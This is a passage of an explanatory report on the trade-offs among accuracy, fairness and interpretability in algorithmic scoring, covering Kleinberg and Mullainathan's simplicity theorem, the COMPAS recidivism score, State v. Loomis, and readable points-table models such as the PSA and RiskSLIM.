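A college that ignores essays in effect picks 30 people at random. The more complex rule in the second row first admits the 15 strong applicants from D. It then fills the other 15 places at random from the remaining 85 people, of whom 30 have strong essays and 35 belong to D. On average this adds 5.3 strong essays and 6.2 members of D. The more complex rule does better than the essay-blind rule on both measures at every admission rate below 100%.

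The third row shows the incentive to discriminate. Here the college cannot see essays, but it knows each applicant's group and that average merit is 0.60 for A applicants and 0.30 for D applicants. If it cares only about merit, it will give all 30 places to A applicants.

In the last row, ranking everyone by essay gives perfect merit, but D's share falls from 50% to 33%. The theorem therefore does not mean that the most accurate rule is the most equitable, or that a disadvantaged group gains whenever an institution uses more information. The college could break ties between strong essays in D's favour, which would keep perfect merit and bring D's share back to 50%. But with 45 places it would admit everyone with a strong essay, and only a third of them belong to D, so this rule is not a strict improvement on ignoring essays either.

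Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite empirical evidence of a similar incentive. "Ban-the-box" policies stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly where such policies took effect. Employers who could no longer see the record may have relied on race instead. The policies were meant to help people with convictions rather than to make hiring rules readable, but they also removed a relevant feature.

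The incentive can be strong enough for group membership to displace features that affect merit. Suppose that applicants have merit if they hold at least two of three qualifications. Each A applicant has a 90% chance of holding each qualification, and each D applicant has a 10% chance. The groups are the same size, and an institution admits half of all applicants but can use only one piece of information. If it uses one of the qualifications, 91% of the people it admits have merit. If it uses group membership, it admits only A applicants, and 97% of them have merit, even though group membership has no effect on merit. A developer who had to keep a model very short and could not use group membership might be drawn to a close proxy, such as a postcode, for the same reason.

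### How the proof works

The proof relies on the fact that a cell's score is an average, so when a cell mixes people of different merit, some score too low and others too high. Kleinberg and Mullainathan improve the rule by moving a few of these people into a new cell and scoring them at their true merit.

If a mixed cell does not specify group membership, it contains the same combinations of features for both groups. Some of its best applicants must therefore belong to D. The new rule moves a small number of these D applicants into a separate cell, which ranks higher because their merit is above the old average. The average merit of the remaining applicants drops slightly, but their cell keeps its rank if the number moved is small enough. At admission rates between the new cell's position and the end of the old cell, the institution now admits more D applicants, who have higher merit than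 the people they displace. At other admission rates, nothing changes.

The harder case is a rule whose mixed cells each contain only A applicants or only D applicants. Moving the best D applicants up might then take them past nobody but other D applicants, which would not raise D's share. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that under such a rule there must be some combination of features for which A applicants get a higher score than D applicants, although their merit is the same. What the new rule does depends on that merit:

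- If it is at least as high as the A applicants' score, a few of the D applicants move up.
- If it is no higher than the D applicants' score, a few of the A applicants move down.
- If it lies between the two scores, a few from each group move into a shared cell.

This step requires the disadvantage condition, because a lower average in D is not enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two features in which average merit is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D. Fewer D applicants have the more important feature, but D applicants are more likely to have the other one, both among people who have the important feature and among people who lack it. A simple rule that uses the important feature and group membership therefore scores D applicants higher than A applicants, at 0.825 against 0.72 among people with the feature and 0.05 against 0.047 among people without it. No other rule beats it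 on both measures. Statisticians use the term Simpson's paradox for this pattern, in which a group has a lower average overall but a higher average in every subdivision.

The incentive result is easier to prove. Under the disadvantage condition, the A applicants in any mixed, group-blind cell have higher average merit than the D applicants. Splitting the cell by group therefore raises the A applicants' score and lowers the D applicants' score.

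### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but not that it is much better. The proof moves only a small fraction of applicants, and the gain may appear only in a narrow range of admission rates. In the essay example the gain is large because the college was ignoring the only thing that mattered. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that in some cases the only improvements involve a lottery, in which two people from the same group with identical features can end up in different cells.

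A more practical obstacle is that the better rule may need to use group membership, as it does in the essay example. A college that does not know who belongs to D can raise merit only by admitting applicants with strong essays in place of those with weak ones, which lowers D's share. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend allowing such rules in the analysis. They point out that "disadvantaged" may refer to where people live or were educated, which institutions often take into account legally, and that lawmakers need to know what is lost by prohibiting such rules. But if the groups are races or sexes, the law may forbid the improved rule. Under it, a D applicant with a strong essay is certain to be admitted, while an A applicant with an equally strong essay has an 18% chance. An employer who ranked men and women this way could expect a discrimination claim. If no lawful rule beats the simple one,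 the theorem gives the employer no reason to abandon it.

The definition of equity matters just as much, because it is based on how many places each group gets rather than how many mistakes the college makes. A college that ignores essays turns away 70% of strong applicants in each group. Under the improved rule, it turns away none of the strong applicants in D and 82% of those in A. The improved rule is more equitable by the theorem's definition, but in this example it is very unfair by the standard of equal error rates, which the simple rule meets perfectly.

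Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, answers part of this objection. Agarwal divides applicants into good and bad, such as borrowers who would and would not repay a loan, and defines unfairness as a weighted sum of mistakes:

unfairness = α × (good D applicants rejected) + β × (bad A applicants accepted) + γ × (good A applicants rejected) + δ × (bad D applicants accepted)

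Here α is at least as large as γ, and β at least as large as δ, so a mistake that harms D counts at least as much as the same kind of mistake that harms A. A perfectly accurate rule is also perfectly fair on this measure, but not on Kleinberg and Mullainathan's equity measure. Agarwal proves that any group-blind rule that pools people with different chances of being good has an alternative that is more accurate, is fairer on this measure and gives D a larger share of places. The proof does not need the disadvantage condition. For a wider class that includes rules using group membership, Agarwal finds an alternative that is more accurate and fairer, but D's share may stay the same unless the condition holds.

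In the essay example, ignoring essays produces 48 mistakes per 100 applicants on average, and the improved rule produces about 34. The college rejects more strong applicants from A, about 25 instead of 21. Agarwal's measure still improves whatever the weights, because the college no longer rejects any of the 10 or so strong applicants from D whom it used to turn away. Agarwal avoids measures based on the gap between groups because they treat a gap that favours D as being as unfair as one that favours A. Neither proof therefore shows that simplicity prevents equal false positive rates, the standard that critics of recidivism scores usually apply.

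Simplicity is also only one route to interpretability. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, like Agarwal, note that their definitions of simplicity leave out linear models, which add up weighted features and can give almost every applicant a different score. Many bail tools are points tables, which are linear models with small whole-number weights. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a more general version of the theorem, which covers any group-blind rule that pools people of different merit, as long as it ranks each pool by its true average. A points table that ignores race gives many different people the same total, so the general version applies to it if higher totals go with higher average risk.

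The theorem also applies to many models that nobody can read. Kleinberg and Mullainathan observe that machine learning methods routinely pool cases to avoid fitting noise, and that developers leave out features that cost too much to collect. Human judges who think in categories, such as stereotypes, also pool people. The loss of equity comes from discarding relevant information, which a developer can do whether or not the model is readable, and this weakens the theorem as an argument against interpretable models in particular. A court that replaced a points table with a neural network trained on the same nine factors might recover some of the lost information, but it would still be using a simplified picture of each defendant.

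Finally, the model assumes that true merit is known, but institutions rarely know it. Courts, for example, observe rearrests rather than offences. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, group membership will help to predict rearrest even when a scoring rule uses every other feature. There is then an incentive to use group membership even if the rule is never simplified, and a rule that seems more efficient may only be better at predicting arrests.

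Entitlement calculations are the exception, because legislators have written down the merit function. But the theorem is of little use there, since the agency only has to follow the law.

### What fair and readable models cost in practice

The theorem does not quantify the loss from using a simple rule, so that loss has to be measured in experiments. Jo and colleagues reported an average accuracy gap of 4.2 percentage points on three standard datasets: 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores, 30,162 people in the 1994 American census and 1,000 German credit customers. They used a solver to search for the most accurate tree of a given depth that kept the gap between groups below a chosen cap. A tree with two levels of questions has 7 nodes, while the random forest they trained on the defendants' data, which combines 100 large trees, had 59,126.

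The accuracy lost by using a readable model varied between datasets. With one fairness method, a neural network was about 3 points more accurate than a two-level tree on the defendants' data, and a random forest about 6 points more accurate on the German data. But these comparisons cover only the levels of inequality that both kinds of model reached. On the defendants' data, the readable trees produced gaps between racial groups from 0 to 0.3, but there were no neural network results below 0.15, the range that would matter most to a court that put equality first. The lack of results in this range does not contradict the theorem, which uses a different measure of fairness and guarantees only that a better complex rule exists; developers still need a training method that can find it.

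Exact optimisation also has limits. Many of the three-level trees were unfinished when the three-hour limit ran out, and Jo and colleagues trained on only 2,700 of the census records. According to *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025), an earlier exact method could only build trees so shallow that their predictions were much worse. However, readable recidivism models have matched the accuracy of complex ones, and *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) cites recent findings that the loss of accuracy may be negligible in some applications.

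Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, studied points tables directly. A Rashomon set is Fazelpour's set *A* of accurate enough models, restricted to models of one type. For a given limit on model size, they used a solver to find the models in the set that most and least favoured a protected group. Among models within 1% of the best training accuracy, the results ranged from highly favourable to significantly unfavourable. A developer may therefore be able to find a much fairer points table with almost the same accuracy. The same search can test an institution's claim that an unequal table is a business necessity.

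Langlade and colleagues also found that stricter limits on size narrowed this range and could disproportionately harm particular groups. This is roughly what Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem would lead one to expect, although they left open whether the theorem extends to this kind of linear score.

But readability also made one kind of unfairness obvious. One points table in the study, which predicts whether a customer will default on a credit card payment, adds 5 points for a recent late payment and 2 points for being female. Anyone who reads the table can ask the lender to remove the line about sex, although other features might still act as proxies for it.

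Readable models can meet stricter definitions of fairness too. A tool may treat women and men equally, and older and younger people equally, yet treat older women badly. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) trained interpretable models that limit bias across combinations of protected traits. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits, so their method adds constraints one at a time. It finds a candidate model, searches for the subgroup for which the model violates the fairness limit most, adds a constraint for that subgroup and solves the problem again. Fewer than ten constraints were often enough.

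One of the measures they use multiplies the gap in selection rates by the subgroup's share of the population. This weighting keeps the estimates reliable but can hide serious harm to small groups. If an employer selects 30% of applicants overall but nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1% of the applicants, the measure is 0.003.

The Swiss study of job training separates how much employment is lost by assigning courses more fairly from how much is lost by making the rules readable. Bearth and colleagues estimated how many of the following 31 months people would spend in work under different assignment rules. In the last column, 0 means no link between a person's group and their course.

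| Rule | Readable | Expected months in work | Link between group and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model | No | 18.17 | 0.10 |
| Complex model, adjusted for fairness | No | 18.15 | 0.03 |
| Short tree without sex or nationality | Yes | 17.88 | 0.27 |
| Short tree, adjusted and translated back | Yes | 17.88 | 0.08 |
| Computer course for everyone | Yes | 17.87 | 0 |

Making the fair rule readable reduced employment by about 0.27 months per person, or eight days. Making the readable rule fairer had almost no effect on average employment. But sending everyone on a computer course was perfectly equal and did nearly as well as any of the trees. The choice between trees hardly mattered for employment here, so the small loss from fairness is weak evidence about decisions where a good rule makes a large difference.

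The average also hides individual gains and losses. Under the fairer tree, about 5% of people could expect less time in work and about 5% could expect more. Both groups were older than the rest and had earned less before losing their jobs. The worst-affected cluster, 185 people, stood to lose about two months of work each.

The translated tree required random draws as well as separate cut-offs for each group. When many people in a group fall exactly at a cut-off, such as having no degree, the rule sends a set percentage of them each way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof uses the same two devices, group membership and lotteries, to improve on simple rules. The Swiss tree shows that a readable rule can include both. A caseworker could follow it step by step, but would have to tell some jobseekers that their course depended on their nationality or on chance.

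## COMPAS: a secret recidivism score accused of racial bias

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Northpointe designed the tool to help corrections staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a ruling on its use in sentencing. Courts then began using it for decisions about defendants' liberty. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide who would go free before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it as the statewide tool in 2012, and sentencing judges also received the scores. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal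 Recidivism Prediction*, also list Michigan, Wyoming and New Mexico among the states using it.

COMPAS draws on 137 items from a questionnaire and the defendant's criminal record. The items include the number of past arrests and how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage. Race is not an input. The software combines the answers into a raw score, then converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing the person with a reference population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A defendant gets separate scores for general and violent reoffending, plus one for behaviour before trial.

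Northpointe has published the general form of the calculation. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula for violent reoffending, in which each *w* is a weight:

violent score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × education and work + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

The company treats the weights, and the way the answers combine into the last three terms, as trade secrets. As described, COMPAS is closer to a long points table than to a neural network, and people cannot follow it mainly because the company will not disclose the points.

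### Two accurate accounts of the same scores

In *Machine Bias*, a story for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called the software biased against Black people. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

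ProPublica compared error rates for the 7,214 defendants with at least two years of records, counting both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.85% of Black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
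| Rated higher risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Rated higher risk and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rated higher risk but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

COMPAS more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants who did not reoffend and more often underestimated the risk of white defendants who did. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

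Northpointe disputed the analysis but, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, declined to share its calculations. It argued publicly that COMPAS predicted equally well for both races. The reporters' figures largely support this. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. When one person who reoffended was compared with one who did not, COMPAS ranked the pair correctly about 62% of the time in either group.

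The scores were also roughly calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate. Where the rates differed, the rate for Black defendants was slightly higher. Among people rated low risk, for example, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, three criminal justice researchers, also rejected the accusation of bias and called the newsroom's statistics faulty.

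Both accounts can be accurate because the base rates differ, as Chouldechova's identity shows. With the figures in the table, it gives:

Black defendants: (1,901 / 1,795) × (805 / 1,369) × (1,369 / 1,901) = 45%

White defendants: (966 / 1,488) × (349 / 505) × (505 / 966) = 23%

If COMPAS had had the same precision and detection rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would still have been only about 27%, so most of the gap would have remained. This explains the gap but does not make it harmless, because hundreds of Black defendants who were not arrested again had carried a label that could have helped keep them in jail.

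### What equal error rates would cost

A court could close the gap only by changing whom it detains. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, asked what the public would lose. They imagined a court that tries to prevent violent crime while limiting the number of people in jail. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and *c* the cost of one detention measured in crimes. The value of a detention policy is then:

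value = sum of (*p* − *c*) over everyone detained

The court gains by detaining people whose *p* is above *c* and loses by detaining anyone below it, so the best policy is a single cut-off for everybody. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if the court must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates, the best policy generally has a different cut-off for each race. In one of their examples, the court detains white defendants whose risk is at least 10% and Black defendants whose risk is at least 20%. It would detain a white defendant with a 12% risk and release a Black defendant with an 18% risk. Reversing a hundred such pairs of decisions would prevent about six more violent crimes while detaining the same number of people.

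Judging by the Broward data, this loss could be large, but a court concerned only with safety could produce stark racial disparities. A single cut-off is also fair in one sense, because it holds everyone to the same standard. However, the calculation treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally burdensome, and it leaves out long-term effects. It also includes only two options, jail and release. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that supervision outside jail, or social services for released defendants, might be fairer and more effective.

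Nobody observes *p*, because court records show arrests rather than crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that this makes the trade-off between fairness and public safety look worse than it is. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit another crime, but the police arrest 24 of the 30 in one group and 15 of the 30 in the other. A score trained on arrests would put the groups' average risks at 24% and 15%. Moving these averages closer together would make the score worse at predicting arrests but could make it better at predicting crime, in which case public safety would not suffer.

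Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that Black people in the COMPAS data received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and that models like COMPAS amplify the bias already in the data. They conclude that fairness constraints need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters, and might improve predictions of violent crime.

Their objection to the accounting is convincing, but they cannot give a correct figure because, as they acknowledge, reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. So nobody can say how much of Broward County's 12-point difference in base rates came from policing. Depending on the answer, equal false positive rates might make the public less safe, safer or neither.

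### Secrecy as the larger fault

Rudin and colleagues think the argument about fairness has distracted people from a more basic fault, the lack of transparency. In their view, the search for a fair score is stagnating because definitions of fairness conflict. They want courts to demand transparency first because it is easy to get, since researchers have already built readable models that predict reoffending just as well.

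To show the effects of secrecy, they tried to work out the formula without access to it. The documentation implies that the score falls linearly with age. If so, a plot of everyone's score against age should have a straight lower edge, made up of people at each age with little or no criminal history. But the edge was bent, and the general score seemed to fall by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from then until 50, and 0.021 after that.

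When Rudin and colleagues subtracted this age effect, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained, and adding race improved the predictions only slightly. They suggested that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But they had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use that feed into the scores. Only the company could check whether those answers explained the rest, whether the researchers' records were wrong, or whether the researchers had misunderstood the model.

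This uncertainty affects the accusation of bias too. ProPublica also estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues reject this estimate because, they say, it assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published model did not assume this, since it sorted people into three age bands, but bands this broad may still make some of the effect of age look like an effect of race.

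Their other, stronger objection is that many of the questionnaire answers are missing. This also affects the estimate by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who used the same newsroom's data. If an unseen answer about employment raises a person's score, and employment differs by race, an analyst can mistake the effect of employment for an effect of race. Ten years after the original story, researchers still disagree about whether race itself affects a COMPAS score, which they could calculate if they had the formula and the answers.

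Rudin and colleagues then tested the most transparent model they could think of, which predicts an arrest within two years for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Black defendants in Broward County had a median age of 27 when assessed, against 33 for white defendants, so the rule wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, by about 10 percentage points. That is about half the gap for COMPAS, so their statement that age alone is "as 'unfair' as COMPAS" goes too far, though they cite a simple model using age and prior offences that does match COMPAS. With such a rule, everyone can see where the gap comes from and argue about whether youth should count against a defendant.

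Secrecy also makes clerical errors harder to find. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, and the errors were independent, about three-quarters of 137-item forms would contain at least one error. Rudin and colleagues list people with long criminal records who had received the lowest possible score for violence. One man had 40 prior charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. They suspect that inputs were wrong or missing but cannot confirm this.

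Errors can also count against a prisoner. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score, and noticed the wrong entry on his form only afterwards. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the entry had affected the score. Transparent tools do not prevent typing mistakes. In California, according to Rudin and colleagues, a mistyped criminal history in a very simple scoring system led to the release of a man who murdered a bystander before his trial. But anyone with that man's record and the scoring rules could have found the mistake.

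These are good reasons to publish the formula, but they do not show that transparency should come before fairness. Publishing the age rule would not stop it from wrongly flagging more Black defendants. Someone would still have to decide whether the gap was acceptable.

### State v. Loomis

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a defendant may see how COMPAS works. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had been the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still relied on the scores, and the judge cited them when ruling out probation.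 Loomis received consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, with six in confinement and the rest under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Defendants have a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check his score without seeing how COMPAS weighed the factors and calculated it. He had some support from earlier rulings that a judge may not keep a sentencing report from the defendant. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

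The court unanimously ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his past arrests, so he could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts made the score misleading. The sentencing judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and Loomis did not claim that the other grounds for it were insufficient.

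The Rodríguez case shows a weakness in this reasoning, because a person can find a wrong answer and still be unable to prove that it mattered. Correct answers also don't establish that the weights are sensible, or that COMPAS works in Wisconsin, where nobody had completed a validation study. Evidence from elsewhere was mixed. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 study described the tool as reliable, although COMPAS's violence scale fell short of the usual standard of accuracy.

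Because COMPAS's method was secret, the judges also could not tell how it used sex. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a cause of crime, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court accepted the use of sex because it improved accuracy, without establishing which side was right. The Broward County figures give some support to the claim about accuracy. In that county, which did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women rated high risk.

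Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused, over her objection, to let Northpointe file a brief. She cited a study in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

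Instead of ordering disclosure, the court required warnings. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must tell the judge that:

- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs factors or determines scores
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
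- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, has no completed validation study for Wisconsin and needs constant monitoring
- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer had made the last point himself. The court also ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

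Some of these warnings would be hard for a judge to act on. A judge who learns that a score may be too high for minority defendants still does not know how much to subtract, or whether to subtract anything in the case at hand. The requirement to give independent reasons is more useful, but it still allows a score to make a judge more confident in a conclusion. The sentencing judge said he used COMPAS this way, to corroborate his other findings. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to set a firmer limit, writing that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell which the judge had done if the judge listed enough other reasons.

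The reporters in Florida could measure the racial gap in error rates from scores, race and later arrests, without seeing the formula. Loomis had his own score, his answers, a lawyer and an expert witness, but still could not learn why COMPAS rated him as it did. He could have learned this from the formula, but not from better statistics on groups. The formula alone would not have been enough to find the gap in error rates.

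The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant's own account, presents the ruling as permission for judges to keep using COMPAS. In 2026, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai still describe the tool as widely used. A defendant in Wisconsin can check the listed answers and point to the warnings under the Loomis ruling, but has no right to see the weights.

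## One-page recidivism scores and how judges used them

A court can avoid the secrecy that Loomis faced by using a one-page score that anyone can recalculate. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with after-the-fact explanations. She counts a model as a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

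An after-the-fact explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. The imitation can't be perfect, or the institution could use it instead of the black box. If it matches the black box for 90% of defendants, one in ten gets a false account, and no defendant can tell whether theirs is false. Even a close imitation can compute scores differently. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so the second model could reproduce a score by using race when the black box never did, which would give defendants the wrong reason for their scores.

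Rudin also points out that judges must combine a score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current charge is. She suspects that many judges do not know this, which a points table would show them.

Rudin's argument depends on the premise that interpretable models lose little accuracy. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading the models to find faults in the data and correcting them. In criminal justice, she cites a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than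 three. Its error rates in Broward County were similar to those of COMPAS. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem does not refute the premise, because it does not quantify how much a simple rule loses.

Rudin suggests that the law could ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Either rule would give developers a reason to keep looking for an interpretable model.

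### How a points table and an additive model work

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) consists of three points tables. Wang and colleagues reproduce the one that predicts new criminal activity before trial:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
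| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A 21-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. His total is 7 out of a possible 13, which a second table converts to 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. If the pending charge turns out to be a clerical error, his total drops to 4 and his score to 3. His lawyer can show this at the hearing with the two tables and the court record.

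The program RiskSLIM produces even shorter tables. It looks for the table that best fits past cases while using few factors and only small whole numbers of points. For new convictions within two years in Kentucky, it gives one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five, counting only arrests that led to a conviction. The total then converts to a probability:

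risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − score))

A score of 0 means a 12% risk, 1 means 27%, 2 means 50% and 3 means 73%.

An explainable boosting machine is less compact. For each factor, it learns a curve whose height is the amount that each value adds to or subtracts from the total:

total = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(prior arrests) + … + a few terms for pairs of factors

An explainable boosting machine adds up values read from curves on charts, then turns the total into a probability with a formula like RiskSLIM's. The curves can capture patterns that whole-number points miss. In a related model that Wang and colleagues built from small steps, a second prior arrest adds 0.68, a third 0.35, a fourth 0.23 and a fifth 0.12, so each further arrest matters less. However, an explainable boosting machine may need dozens of charts, and its curves can rise and fall in ways that are hard to justify. A judge can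 read any one chart, but few people could work out a defendant's total by hand.

### Twelve predictions in Florida and Kentucky

Wang and colleagues compared these models with complex ones on records of 1,954 cases in Broward County and 250,778 people in Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of reoffending (any, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) over six months and two years, for twelve tasks in each place. They counted any new charge in Broward County, but in Kentucky they counted only charges that led to a conviction, to reduce the influence of policing.

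They measured accuracy by how often a model gave a higher score to someone who reoffended than to someone who did not. Guessing would get 50%. These are the results for any reoffending within two years:

| Model | Form | Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Many trees combined | 65.5% | 75.9% |
| Explainable boosting machine | One curve per factor | 66.4% | 75.1% |
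| RiskSLIM | Short points table | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| PSA | Points table | 60.5% | 71.1% |
| COMPAS | Secret formula | 63.1% | Not tested |

On the six two-year tasks in Kentucky, the best interpretable model was always within 0.9 percentage points of the best complex one. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretable models involve no practical loss of accuracy. This is convincing for the explainable boosting machine, but less so for RiskSLIM's one-page table. RiskSLIM trailed the boosted trees by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points on these tasks. It also predicted reoffending of any kind no better than the PSA, even though the PSA's developers used cases from about 300 jurisdictions rather than fitting it to Kentucky. The Broward figures are too imprecise for fine comparisons.

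Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, found a larger gap among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia. Boosted trees ranked pairs of people correctly 81% of the time, against 77% for a readable linear model and 74% for a decision tree. No model was best on all three of accuracy, fairness and interpretability. But they did not try an explainable boosting machine, and their decision tree had 64 end points, so the results do not show how well the best readable model would have done. The data came from a government contest that rewarded accuracy and fairness but not interpretability, and one winning team admitted that it had "gamed" the fairness measure.

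Wang and colleagues tested fairness only in Kentucky, because the groups in Broward County were too small. They checked calibration and whether each score ranked people equally well in every group. For any reoffending within two years, RiskSLIM and the explainable boosting machine were roughly calibrated between Black and white people and between men and women. The PSA's raw total failed the calibration test at high values, which few people had, but its six-level version passed. The gap in ranking accuracy between Black and white people was 0.3 percentage points for RiskSLIM, 0.9 for the explainable boosting machine and 2.1 for the PSA's raw total. For violent reoffending, RiskSLIM roughly passed the calibration test, while the explainable boosting machine failed it despite being the more accurate of the two.

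These tests do not address critics' complaint about COMPAS's false positive rates. For a numerical score, the nearest equivalent to comparing those rates is to compare the average scores of people in each group who did not reoffend. Wang and colleagues omitted this comparison because it requires a judgement about whether records of prior offences are biased. Readers can at least see from the tables which factors affect the score. For instance, RiskSLIM's table for violent reoffending in Kentucky gives men an extra point, whereas the judges in Loomis could not find out how COMPAS used sex.

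The models also did worse when Wang and colleagues trained them in one place and tested them in the other. For any reoffending within two years, complex models from Kentucky lost 3.5 to 6.0 percentage points of accuracy in Broward County compared with local models. Readable models from Broward County lost 4.6 to 12.0 points in Kentucky. Age may be one reason, since the risk of reoffending peaked between 18 and 29 in Broward County but in the early to mid-30s in Kentucky. Age appears in nearly all of RiskSLIM's Broward tables but in only two of the twelve for Kentucky.

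The 21-year-old scores 2 on RiskSLIM's Broward table, a risk of 50%. The table gives one point each for being 31 or younger, for a charge in the last three years and for four or more prior misdemeanour charges. If his one conviction came from a single arrest, he scores 0 on the Kentucky table, a risk of 12%. The risks differ partly because the Broward model predicts charges and the Kentucky model predicts convictions. Wang and colleagues recommend building models locally and updating them, which is easier for a state than for a small county.

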